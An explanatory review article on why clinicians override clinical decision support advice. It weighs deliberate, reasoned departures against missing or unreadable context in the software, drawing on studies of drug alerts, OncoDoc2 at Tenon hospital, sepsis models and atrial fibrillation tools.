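# Why clinicians override algorithmic recommendations: deliberate non-compliance or missing context

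## What an override is and why its cause is disputed

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. It ranges from the simplest tools, which warn a doctor that two drugs interact, to the newest, which use a language model to comment on the doctor's notes during the visit. Clinicians often depart from this advice by rejecting, changing or ignoring it, and any such decision is called an override.

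Researchers have counted overrides for more than two decades and still disagree about the cause. Some attribute many of them to deliberate non-compliance, meaning that a clinician has read and understood the advice and chooses against it. Others point to missing context, meaning facts about the patient or the setting that affect whether the advice is right but that the tool was not given or cannot interpret. Still others blame habit, overload, fear or error.

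The disagreement is old. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) listed good reasons to override an alert, for example that the patient had already taken the drug without harm or had no good alternative. It also cited studies in which clinicians overrode or ignored 54 to 91% of the software's suggestions. Nearly all the alerts in those studies were correct by the rules behind them, so most observers would have considered ignoring them bad practice.

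Regulators expect some overrides. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration sets out which decision support programs it regulates as medical devices. The document describes a clinician who weighs a recommendation along with "other information and factors" they know. For programs it does not regulate as devices, the agency recommends that the output point out missing or corrupted input data so that clinicians can apply their own judgement.

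### What counts as an override

The answer depends on the kind of tool.

- Drug alerts appear while a clinician is ordering a medicine. They warn of an allergy, an interaction, a wrong dose, a duplicate, or a danger to an old patient or one with failing kidneys. The clinician overrides by going ahead with the order, often after picking a reason from a menu.
- Guideline reminders propose a step that a published guideline recommends and that the patient's record lacks. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied one that suggested blood pressure drugs for people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors had to accept it, put it off to the next visit, or override it and give a reason.
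- Risk scores estimate a probability, such as the chance of a future heart attack. A probability contains no instruction, so someone must first fix the level at which treatment is due. An override is then a decision that falls on the other side of that line.
- Image readers label a scan or photograph as showing a disease or not. Here the override is a final diagnosis that differs from the label.
- Language-model assistants write several suggestions at once, and a clinician can take one and leave the next.

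That last habit makes overrides of language models hard to count. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant that showed a red signal when it detected a critical concern. In 1,000 red-signal encounters across 16 Kenyan clinics, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23% if only outright refusal counts, and about 80% if partial compliance counts too. In an earlier evaluation in Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers checked whether clinicians altered their notes. Clinicians left them unaltered in 62% of 1,469 encounters, although the guidance matched local guidelines 99% of the time. Some may have ignored good advice, while others may have had nothing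 to alter because their notes already agreed with it.

### How far the rates differ, and why they do not compare

Drug alerts have the highest override rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46.2 to 96.2%. Researchers also often quote a range of 49 to 96%, which is repeated in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Rates vary a good deal by type of alert. Clinicians overrode 82 to 97% of dose warnings, but anywhere from about 2 to 87% of warnings about drugs for older patients. Some newer alerts have rates below the usual range. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers based on a patient's genes and found an overall override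 rate of 37%, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

Override rates are much lower among image readers and for some guideline tools. Radiologists disagreed with software on 16% of the scans it had flagged for a clot in the lung and 3% of those it had not, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). Physicians using the breast cancer tool OncoDoc2 departed from about a quarter of all its advice, but from less than a tenth of the advice that matched the guideline, according to *Physicians' Attitudes Towards the Advice of a Guideline-Based Decision Support System* (Bouaud, Spano and colleagues).

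Override rates for drug alerts and image readers count different kinds of cases, so they don't show that doctors trust image readers and distrust drug alerts. A drug alert appears only when a clinician has entered an order that breaks a rule, so every case counted starts as a disagreement, whereas an image reader gives a result for every scan, including the plain ones nobody would dispute. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that 374,133 medication orders set off 39,286 alerts. Even if physicians had overridden every alert, they would have departed from the software on at most about one order in ten.

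Both ways of counting can be applied to the data from one experiment. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images unaided, and again three months later with the software's diagnosis shown, which produced 1,300 pairs of readings. The unaided diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 pairs, and in 104 of those the reader still disagreed with the software after seeing its diagnosis. The rejection rate is therefore 20.8% of disagreements, or 8% of all pairs. Published rates for drug alerts resemble the first figure, and those for image readers resemble the second.

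An override click also doesn't reliably show what the clinician did next. In the kidney disease study, doctors overrode the reminder 59.6% of the time and put it off another 14.6%. In 650 of the 742 overrides, they said they planned to repeat the blood pressure reading, review the chart or talk to the patient. Patients whose doctors saw the reminder received the recommended care more often (49.9%) than patients whose doctors did not (34.6%). Samal and colleagues infer that the reminder influenced doctors who then wrote the order elsewhere in the record.

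Even a carefully counted override rate does not show why clinicians overrode the recommendations. In the study of gene-based warnings, 845 of the 882 overrides concerned patients who had received such a painkiller before. The physicians may have known that these patients tolerated the drug, or they may have been renewing a familiar prescription without much thought. A high rate may also reflect poor alerts. Reviewers for *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts, for drugs chosen because physicians often overrode the warnings, and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of nurses' work with hospital software, warns that an override is "not a direct synonym for fatigue, inattention, or unsafe care".

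Many hospital databases cannot show why clinicians override recommendations. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of a Korean emergency department, used a database that included neither the reasons for overrides nor patient outcomes. Where systems do collect reasons, each tends to have its own menu of options. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, gathered 150 reasons from six organisations and found no standard scheme for classifying them, which makes it hard to apply one hospital's findings to another.

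### Three questions in one

Arguments about overrides tend to run together three questions that need separate answers.

An override is a decision about the patient only if the clinician read and understood the advice before declining it. Closing the alert unread leaves the same trace. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention that sets in after many alerts of little use, leads clinicians to do this. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that deploys such tools, divide overrides into five types by whether they stem from context, judgement, workflow, local protocol or the clinician's own capability. They accept that nobody observes the type directly and that analysts have to infer it from patterns.

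A clinician may override a tool because they know something that its data does not contain. Economists and statisticians call this private information. The term is narrower than missing context, which also covers facts in the data that the tool cannot interpret.

Researchers usually assess overrides by reading charts, and they call an override appropriate if reviewers applying a stated standard judge it clinically justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and for drug interactions alone from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts, the hospitals and the standards. Clinicians can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Automation bias produces no override, so a low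 override rate does not prove good judgement.

An override is deliberate when a clinician knowingly departs from the tool's recommendation, while "missing context" refers to information the tool lacked. A single override can therefore involve both.

### One patient, several explanations

An 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke by allowing clots to form in the heart. She also has high blood pressure, which is a comorbidity, an illness other than the one the advice concerns. A tool adds up her risk factors and advises an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and raises the risk of bleeding, but her physician does not prescribe it.

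| | Context was missing | No context was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **The physician read the advice and decided against it** | She refused the drug; or she bled recently and nobody recorded it; or the bleed is on record but the tool cannot weigh it | The physician had the same facts as the tool and judged the risk of bleeding to be worse |
| **The physician clicked past the advice** | She had bled recently, and the physician did not know | Nothing stood in the way of treatment |

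Suppose the physician agreed with the tool, explained the risk of stroke and offered the drug, but the patient refused it. The override is deliberate, but it also rests on missing context, because the software has no field for her wishes. If the patient understood what she was refusing, the physician acted rightly. The only change the clinic might need is a way to record her refusal, so that the tool does not repeat the advice at every visit.

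Or suppose she bled from a stomach ulcer last month, went to another hospital, and told her physician about it, but nobody entered it in the record. The physician again knowingly departs from the recommendation, this time because of private information, and withholding the drug is probably right for now. The formula may be sound, but it lacks this fact, which the physician can enter as a medical exception, a recorded reason for not giving a particular patient a recommended treatment.

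If the bleed is already on record, the physician has no private information. The bleed may be recorded in a discharge letter that the software cannot read, or under a code that its formula leaves out. The software is still missing context, and unless developers change it, it will give the same advice for every patient with a recent bleed.

If the physician clicked past the advice and nothing ruled out treatment, the patient goes unprotected because of an oversight. The remedy is then to change the physician's practice or remove the useless alerts that made clicking a habit. But the patient may have had a bleed that the physician didn't know about. In that case the override was right by luck, and a reviewer who later learned of the bleed might well judge it appropriate.

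The remaining possibility is that the physician had all the facts the tool had and still judged bleeding to be the greater danger. The patient's chart alone would not show whether this was sound judgement about a woman of 82 or automation neglect, which means giving a machine's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants.

Real records mix these cases. In *An Automated Clinical Alert System for Newly-Diagnosed Atrial Fibrillation*, Cook, Enders and colleagues (2015) examined an alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They read the charts of 91 high-risk patients who did not receive warfarin, an anticoagulant, after the alert. Surgery was planned for 21, the team had chosen aspirin for 17, five had a history of bleeding in the gut, and one had refused. Fifteen charts contained no reason. According to the notes, ten more patients were taking warfarin or were due to take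 it, but it was not on their medication lists, so some of these may not have been overrides at all. Charts from a year earlier, before there was an alert to override, contained much the same reasons. In *Thromboprophylaxis for Patients with High-risk Atrial Fibrillation and Flutter*, which covers 227 patients whom emergency departments sent home without an anticoagulant, a larger share of charts, 38.8%, contained no reason.

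Misunderstanding why doctors override advice can lead to the wrong fix. Singh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 35 of 50 primary care doctors override sound advice to start a heart failure drug because they have never started one themselves. If developers took those overrides as evidence that the advice was wrong, they would change the tool to stop giving it, when the doctors needed training. The opposite mistake is to treat every override as a lapse and make overriding harder. The kidney disease reminder was a hard stop, which doctors could not close without responding. In four cases they appear to have ordered a drug through it by accident, and one patient wrote to ask about a blood pressure medicine on her list that she had never taken.

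## The view that clinicians depart from advice deliberately and for good reason

Expert panels write guidelines by reading the clinical trials on a disease and recommending what works best for most people who have it. Trials report average effects, which can hide large differences between patients. Suppose that in a trial a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it. The panel will probably recommend it. But some patients are four times as likely to bleed from the drug as the people in the trial. If their risk of stroke is no higher than average, the drug will cause 40 bleeds per 1,000 of them and still prevent only 20 strokes. A physician who withholds it from such a patient departs from a sound guideline and is probably right to do so.

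On this view, fitting general advice to one person is an ordinary part of a physician's work. *Harnessing experience*, an article on the gap between research evidence and clinical practice, describes evidence-based medicine as resting largely on average treatment effects, which leaves clinicians to work out with each patient whether a guideline is suitable. *Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines* mentions harsher complaints that guidelines standardise practice around the average and prevent discretion in individual cases. Software that applies a guideline passes on the same general advice, so the argument also applies when clinicians override its recommendations.

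Reviews of guideline use count deliberate departure among the causes of non-adherence. *Why don't physicians follow clinical practice guidelines?* lists disagreement with the guideline as a barrier, and *Healthcare providers' adherence to breast cancer guidelines in Europe* (Niño de Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2020) includes "intentional decisions". Both reviews also list other causes, such as not knowing the guideline. To isolate deliberate departures, researchers need to study clinicians who are known to have seen the advice.

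### A model of the decision to depart

Jacques Bouaud and Brigitte Séroussi, who helped build the breast cancer tool OncoDoc2, set out a model of clinicians' departures from advice in *Revisiting the EBM Decision Model to Formalize Non-compliance with Computerized CPGs* (2011). EBM is evidence-based medicine, and CPGs are clinical practice guidelines.

Bouaud and Séroussi add clinicians' preferences to a model that treats a medical decision as a combination of research evidence, the patient's clinical state and the patient's preferences. The clinician's expertise lies in combining these three. Clinicians have no preferences of their own in the original model, so two skilled doctors who saw the same patient and knew the same research should reach the same decision, but in practice they often don't.

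A guideline tool puts the recommendation in front of the clinicians, who can then no longer depart from it because they forgot it or never knew it. If they still depart, the explanation should lie in one of the influences on the decision. Larburu, Muro and colleagues, in *Augmenting Guideline-based CDSS with Experts' Knowledge*, a later paper that Bouaud and Séroussi co-wrote, explain the four reasons that the 2011 study reported:

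- Patient preferences: a patient who has heard the benefits and risks of each option chooses a different treatment.
- Evolution of medical knowledge: newer research has overtaken the guideline, or doctors now take account of something that the guideline does not consider.
- Specific situations: the case is rare or poorly studied, for example a very old patient or a tumour that has only just begun to invade the surrounding tissue.
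- Medical choice: the clinicians put their own decision above the recommendation.

Reasons that fit none of these categories go under "others". The most common reason was medical choice by the tumour board, the meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment.

That result supports the claim that clinicians override on purpose, but it provides little evidence about whether they had good reason. A colleague could check a patient's refusal with the patient, or look up a newer trial, but has nothing comparable to check when the recorded reason is "medical choice", because noting that a board preferred another treatment adds little to noting that it departed from the guideline.

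### The Tenon hospital

The most detailed evidence for deliberate departure comes from Tenon hospital in Paris, where the breast cancer board used OncoDoc2 routinely for almost three years. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* describes the tool as a decision tree with 69 clinical parameters and 2,305 paths. A doctor answers questions about the patient, the tumour and earlier treatment until the path ends at one or more recommended plans.

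Séroussi, Messai and colleagues (2013) report in *Profils patients associés à la non conformité des décisions aux recommandations* that the board knew the recommended plans when it made its decision. They counted a decision as compliant if it matched at least one of those plans or was a more general version of one. The board's members had drawn up the local guideline together, so they almost certainly knew it and are unlikely to have resented it as an outsider's rule.

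An earlier study at the hospital compared decisions before and after the board began to use the tool. Departures fell from 21% of decisions to 7%. *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* reports that missing steps in treatment plans were the main cause of departures in the first period and became far less common in the second. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Still, about two thirds of the original departures seem not to have been firm choices, because they disappeared once the board could see the recommended plan. Those that remained are more likely to have been deliberate.

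*Which breast cancer decisions remain non-compliant with guidelines* examined these remaining departures. Of 1,624 decisions about invasive breast cancer between 2007 and 2009, 8.3% (about 135) departed from the guideline. The researchers used a regression to find which patient features made a departure more likely, holding the other features constant. Women over 80 had an odds ratio of 7.7, meaning that their odds of a departure were 7.7 times those of the comparison group.

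| Decision | Patients for whom departures were more likely | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Over 80 years old | 7.7 (3.7–15.7) |
| Whether to operate again | Microinvasive tumour, which has only just begun to spread into nearby tissue | 5.2 (1.5–17.5) |
| Whether to operate again | Microinvasion found at surgery beside a single invasive tumour | 4.2 (1.4–12.5) |
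| Whether to operate again | Treatment such as chemotherapy before the first operation | 4.2 (1.1–15.1) |
| Treatment after surgery | Under 35 years old | 4.7 (1.9–11.4) |
| Treatment after surgery | Tumour with hormone receptors and an excess of the growth protein HER2 | 15.7 (3.1–78.7) |
| Treatment after surgery | No earlier surgery on the lymph nodes of the armpit | 17.2 (5.1–58.1) |

The intervals are wide because there were few departures to analyse. The true figure for the HER2 group could be anywhere from 3 to 78, so the table is a better guide to which patients the board treated differently than to how much more often it did so.

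The researchers concluded that the problem was the guideline's weak content for patients like these, not the use of the software. Their explanation makes sense for the oldest patients. *Treatment recommendations for older women with breast cancer* notes that about 30% of Dutch cases occur in women over 70, yet trials often exclude older patients, and those who do take part tend to be unusually healthy. A guideline that advises surgery for a frail 85-year-old woman therefore relies on results from younger, fitter women.

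Microinvasive tumours are a clearer case, because the guidelines conflicted. Séroussi and colleagues looked at 198 decisions about a second operation, and the board departed from the guideline in 28 of them. The local guideline treated a microinvasive tumour as invasive, while the national guideline treated it as a tumour that had not yet spread into nearby tissue. No scientific evidence supported either position, and the board members sometimes declined to follow the rule they had written themselves. In other cases the guideline called for removing lymph nodes from the armpit, but the board judged that another operation was not the best choice for the patient.

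At Tenon the departures clustered among particular kinds of patients, several of which researchers had rarely studied. This pattern is the best reason to think that the departures were intentional, because careless mistakes should turn up among patients of every kind. The doctors, hospital, guideline and software stayed the same throughout, so none of them explains why the board followed the advice for one patient and not for the next.

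However, a cluster of departures can also have a bad cause. If the board had habitually undertreated old women, the odds ratio for patients over 80 would look the same. Séroussi and colleagues explained the pattern after finding it, and did not grade the evidence behind each recommendation and then test whether departures followed the grades.

Their method made the pattern look more consistent than it was. They kept every patient feature associated with compliance or departure at a significance threshold of 20% instead of the usual 5%, then deleted the instances that ran against each association as noise. At the 5% threshold, microinvasion was the main feature still associated with departures. The regression is stronger evidence, but it also assumes that doctors entered the patient's details into the tool correctly, and Bouaud and colleagues found that they did not always do so.

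It is also unclear how far the Tenon results apply elsewhere. *Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers' compliance* found 12 studies of decision support for breast cancer guidelines, 11 of which concerned OncoDoc. A board that discusses each patient with the recommended plan on display has much more opportunity to make a considered choice than a doctor who gets a drug alert halfway through a prescription.

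### When the patient chooses

Many departures from a tumour board's advice come from patients. Ankolekar, van der Heijden and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician perspectives on clinical decision support systems in lung cancer*, followed 257 patients at a Dutch radiotherapy clinic and compared the treatment each received with the one their board had advised. No software was involved, so the study measures how often patients turn down expert advice in general.

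Twenty-eight patients, or 10.9%, received a different treatment from the one advised. In 13 cases the advised treatment had become medically impossible, for example because the tumour had grown or the patient had become too weak. In 14 cases the patient preferred a different treatment. Two wanted more intensive treatment than the board had advised, and 12 wanted less. Eight of the 12 chose radiotherapy alone over radiotherapy with chemotherapy, three chose to have the two treatments one after the other instead of together, and one chose a lower dose.

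These patients accepted treatment but wanted a milder form of it, and it is hard to call their choices errors. The board had met before the pulmonary oncologist presented its advice to them. The study probably understates how often patients decline advice, because it covered only people who went on to have radiotherapy and so left out anyone who turned down all treatment.

An Austrian study, *Evidence-based cancer care*, found a similar share. It compared a hospital board's recommendations for 579 patients with breast or bowel cancer against German guidelines and found major deviations in 60. Patient preference accounted for 24 of these and other illnesses for nine. In another 24, the board had not recommended surgery, which describes the deviation but doesn't explain it. "Medical choice" in the French model has the same limitation.

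Outside cancer care, patients' wishes seem to explain less. Ronda, Dijkhorst-Oei and colleagues (2018), in *Cluster randomised trial on the effectiveness of a computerised prompt to refer*, tested a message that Dutch doctors saw when a patient with type 2 diabetes was in the wrong place for treatment under national guidelines. It could advise a general practitioner to consult a hospital specialist or refer the patient to one, or advise a specialist to send the patient back. The researchers asked doctors to discuss the advice with the patient and to give a reason if they overruled it.

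General practitioners said they would follow only 5.9% of the messages that advised consulting a specialist and 8.2% of those that advised a referral. Of the 541 reasons they gave for not consulting, the most common was that they wanted to adjust the treatment themselves first (182), while the patient's request accounted for 57. The patient's request made up 6.7% of the reasons for not referring. It made up 40% of specialists' reasons for keeping a patient in hospital care, but that is only six reasons out of 15.

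The trial is therefore better evidence that doctors override on purpose than that they do so for the patient's sake. Ronda and colleagues suspect that some doctors disagreed with the rules, such as the one that called for referring very overweight patients. Specialists and general practitioners had set those rules by consensus, with little research behind them. This fits the findings at Tenon, where departures were also concentrated on weakly supported recommendations.

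### Value judgements inside a recommendation

Patients' values can give them good reason to reject advice even from a tool with perfect information about their bodies, because a recommendation also depends on a judgement about which outcomes matter most. *Role of patient preferences in clinical practice guidelines* (Gärtner et al., 2019) points out that many treatment decisions depend on what the patient prefers, especially when the benefit is small or uncertain and the harms affect quality of life.

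The philosopher Rosalind McDougall applied this to software in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019). Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Any ranking needs a standard, such as how long patients survive. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects may want a different ranking. McDougall argues that if the standard is fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to paternalism, with the software's makers in effect deciding what patients should want.

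Birch, Creel and colleagues made a related argument about diagnosis in *Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values* (2022). Software that labels a scan as suspicious or clear has to turn a probability into a yes or no. The cut-off depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm, and patients differ about that.

A patient can believe a tool's estimate of their cancer risk and still reasonably decline the biopsy it recommends. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has cancer, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of a needless biopsy. A biopsy is worth having if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). A patient who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy should therefore accept one at any probability above 5%. For a patient who thinks it is only four times as bad,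 the cut-off is 20%. If a tool recommends a biopsy above 10% and estimates both patients' risk at 12%, the biopsy is worth having for the first patient but not for the second.

In *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019), a reply to McDougall, Ezio Di Nucci objects, among other things, that she conflates advice with decisions. He argues that a system giving evidence-based advice leaves the doctor and patient free to decide otherwise, so it need not threaten the patient's autonomy. He is right that the final choice stays with them, but they can correct for the system's standard only if they know what it is, and a ranked list does not make that obvious.

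A different reply accepts the argument and blames the design of the tool. McDougall herself wants software that can adapt to a patient's goals. Ankolekar and colleagues recommend that tools set out the harms and benefits of several treatments instead of advising a single one. With a tool like that, a patient who chose the milder treatment would not be overriding a recommendation.

The argument also justifies fewer overrides than it appears to. It gives patients a reason to reject advice, but gives physicians one only when they know what the patient wants. A physician who withholds chemotherapy because patients of that age generally dislike it is replacing the software's standard with a guess about what this patient wants.

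### Deliberate choices that may be mistaken

Clinicians who decline advice may still have used it. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Delft University of Technology, covers 21 studies of how clinicians interact with machine-learning tools. Clinicians often doubted the predictions, particularly because the tools lacked contextual information. Yet even when they disregarded a prediction, it often led them to reconsider their own judgement, order another test or consult a colleague.

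Nobody knows how often this happens. The review drew on qualitative research in which clinicians mostly described their own behaviour, and most of the tools were prototypes or mock-ups not yet used in daily care. Some of the testimony conflicts with this view. An emergency physician said of a score for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that "most of us ignore it" because it did not help with what to do next. Ignoring the score is deliberate, but it is a single decision about the tool and involves no new thought about each patient.

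A considered decision can also turn out badly. In the diabetes trial, many general practitioners sensibly planned to adjust the treatment before involving a specialist. If the adjustments had brought blood sugar or blood pressure back within the guideline's limits, the patient could have counted as correctly placed at the end of the year without a referral. Yet 642 of the 817 patients who started in the wrong setting were still in it a year later. Overall, 12.4% of patients in the practices that received messages had moved from the wrong setting to the right one, against 10.6% in the other practices, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors may have had good reasons that the guideline ignored, but there is no sign that their plans worked better than usual care.

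Physicians can also sincerely misjudge what a patient wants. The systematic review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* includes a survey that gave both groups the same choices. One choice was between 19 months of life on a combination of immunotherapy drugs, with a 36% chance of severe side effects, and nine months on standard immunotherapy, with a 15% chance. Of the physicians, 70% chose the longer life, compared with 45% of the patients. When the choice was between 24 months on the combination and three pain-free months without treatment of the tumour, 80% of physicians and 50% of patients chose the longer life.

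The two groups agreed when the extra life was only a month, with more than 80% of each choosing the milder treatment. When a lot of time was at stake, a physician in this survey who relied on their own preferences would have misjudged many patients, usually by overtreating them. A physician who assumed that every patient wanted the milder option would have been wrong about half of them in the second example.

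Physicians can avoid the problem by asking, but the Dutch interviews suggest that they often do not ask directly. Ankolekar and colleagues interviewed nine lung cancer specialists and found that patients' preferences seldom became explicit. Several specialists said there was rarely more than one suitable treatment to discuss, and two said patients rarely asked about alternative radiotherapy schedules. Two wanted a tool to help patients work out their preferences. One of them suggested a form on which patients would score how much each side effect would trouble them, then discuss the scores with the doctor before choosing a treatment.

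## The view that the tool lacks the context needed to judge the patient

The form that the Dutch specialist proposed would also record what the patient wants, which decision support usually lacks. Clinicians name many other things that software lacks, such as what they learn from examining patients, remembering how earlier treatments went and hearing about care at other hospitals. A tool has only the data that someone entered in a format it can use. If most overrides stem from this missing information, they correct the tool's mistakes, and pressing clinicians to comply would harm patients.

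### The broken-leg case

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic illustration in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, based on his age and other facts about him. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should set the formula aside, however good its past predictions were. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the formula may not have included any.

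Clinicians who override a tool often believe they have relevant information about the patient that the tool doesn't take into account. But the psychologist Paul Meehl did not think that experts were usually right to depart from a formula. In nearly all the studies he reviewed, formulas predicted at least as well as experts did. He later argued, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that experts identify too many cases as exceptions to the formula.

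Overriding a formula's yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a formula is right for 90 patients in 100, and an expert overrides it for six of the 10 it gets wrong but also for 14 of the 90 it gets right. The expert has caught most of the formula's errors, but the number of right answers has fallen from 90 to 82.

Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, answers that these comparisons tested single decisions in the laboratory, outside any clinical context. An expert who gets only the file the formula used cannot notice a broken leg. This is a fair objection to some of the studies, but others dealt with real outcomes. In a comparison that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928, psychiatrists were slightly better than a simple count of favourable factors at predicting which prisoners would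 succeed on parole. They were much worse at predicting who would fail, and left many cases undecided.

The American psychologist Gordon Allport had a more radical objection to formulas. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. One can argue that a tool lacks context while accepting that statistics apply to individuals, because the argument requires only that one more fact can move a patient into a group that needs different treatment.

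### Three ways a fact can be missing

Clinical software can miss a broken leg for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

- Nobody recorded the fact. A doctor notices that a patient looks far more ill than her test results suggest, and writes nothing down. The tool will lack this until someone enters it.
- Someone recorded the fact where the software cannot read it. A patient had a mammogram at another hospital and her doctor typed the result into a note, but the reminder checks only a coded field. Developers could fix this by linking the two hospitals' records or by making the notes readable.
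- The software reads the fact but cannot interpret it. Two patients report the same breathlessness. One has had it for ten years, while the other was walking in the hills last week. A tool that gives both the same score needs a better model of what the symptom means, and more data entry will not help.

A tool could be missing a lot of context. Schuler, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Context factors in clinical decision-making*, reviewed 84 studies of what influences physicians' decisions and extracted 946 factors. They excluded laboratory values, vital signs and other factors tied directly to the main disease, which are the data that tools use most. They grouped the rest under the patient, the physician, the family, colleagues, the institution and the treatment.

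However, not every factor that influences a decision should influence it. Many of the 946 factors concern the physician, including age, skills and knowledge, and a tool that adjusted its advice to the doctor's age would not judge the patient any better. The review also counted factors that the original studies found had no effect.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Intensive care should be a good place to find unrecorded facts, because doctors there examine their patients many times a day. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for real past cases of sepsis with advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The model had learned from earlier patients' records which treatments tended to precede survival. For each four-hour period, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors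 (drugs that raise blood pressure).

Eleven of the clinicians said a useful next step would be to check the patient at the bedside, either by raising the patient's legs to find out whether more fluid would help or by doing an ultrasound scan. One said this would provide "reliable, better quality data than the algorithm has available". Three mentioned the patient's general appearance.

These clinicians are probably right that a bedside check adds information, but they couldn't do one in the study, where they had only the numerical data and a short description of each patient. Information the tool lacks can explain an override only if the clinician has it, so bedside findings cannot explain why these clinicians often departed from the advice. They chose the model's exact combination about 42% of the time when they could see its advice, and 33% of the time when they could not.

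Other comments suggest different reasons. Eight clinicians expected the model to follow the standard guideline, which calls for fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. Five, mostly the more experienced, judged the model by whether it agreed with what they would have done. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the early vasopressors the model recommended were the better choice, and some evidence favours giving them early.

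The advice made no difference to 45 of the 72 decisions clinicians made with it, and they adopted it completely in another 12. But half of the clinicians sometimes "negotiated", accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others. One decided to start vasopressors as advised, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed with a small dose of a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three either adopted it completely or decided for themselves, and two always accepted at least part of it.

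Negotiation exposed a real fault in the model, which lay in how it represented intensive care and had little to do with the individual patient. The developers had set its five dose levels by dividing up past four-hour periods. Patients presumably received little fluid in most of those periods, so the third level was only 75 millilitres over four hours. "To me that's like sprinkling water on her," one clinician said. Doctors usually give a larger amount quickly and check the effect within an hour or two, which the model's four-hour steps cannot represent.

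### Facts that the software cannot read

A Dutch team turning a guideline into software encountered facts that the software could not read. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2013) describes the tool, which advises general practitioners on drugs to prevent clots. It receives the list of diagnoses, current medicines and the past year's laboratory results from the patient's record. If the patient has no contraindication, meaning a condition that makes anticoagulants too dangerous, the tool calculates the CHADS2 risk score. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more each add one point, and an earlier stroke or mini-stroke adds two. The tool recommends an anticoagulant for a score of two or more and a weaker antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for a lower score.

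The team could not put all of the guideline into the tool. The guideline mentions bleeding at the back of the eye, but general practitioners' records had no code for it. It also mentions severe kidney failure and liver failure without defining "severe", so the team had to choose cut-offs.

Stroke records were also often incomplete or inaccurate. The general code for stroke covers both clots and bleeds in the brain. A 60-year-old with that code and no other risk factor scores two points, so the tool would recommend an anticoagulant. That makes sense after a clot but could be dangerous after a bleed. The team therefore had the software prompt the doctor for the type of stroke.

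Before their trial began, Arts and colleagues predicted that doctors would have some valid reasons to depart from the advice, such as the patient's preference, uncertainty about the diagnosis, or a drug that a specialist had prescribed. They expected almost all other departures to result from incomplete records. In their view, a contraindication could not justify ignoring the tool, because the tool already checked for contraindications, and a doctor who knew of one should update the record.

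That argument fails in the case they describe. A doctor who withholds an anticoagulant because of bleeding in the eye cannot update the record to show this, because no code for it exists. The doctor would be following the guideline that the tool is meant to apply, even while overriding the tool.

Even when a suitable field exists, clinicians may not use it. *Use and satisfaction with key functions*, a survey of American primary care providers, asked where they recorded mammograms done outside their health system. About two thirds had a consistent place for the results. Of those providers, 44% typed the results into a note as free text, and only 32% used the section their organisation recommended. A reminder that checks only that section will keep recommending mammograms that patients have already had. The Mayo Clinic's atrial fibrillation alert had a similar weakness because some patients'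 warfarin was recorded in their notes but not in their medication lists.

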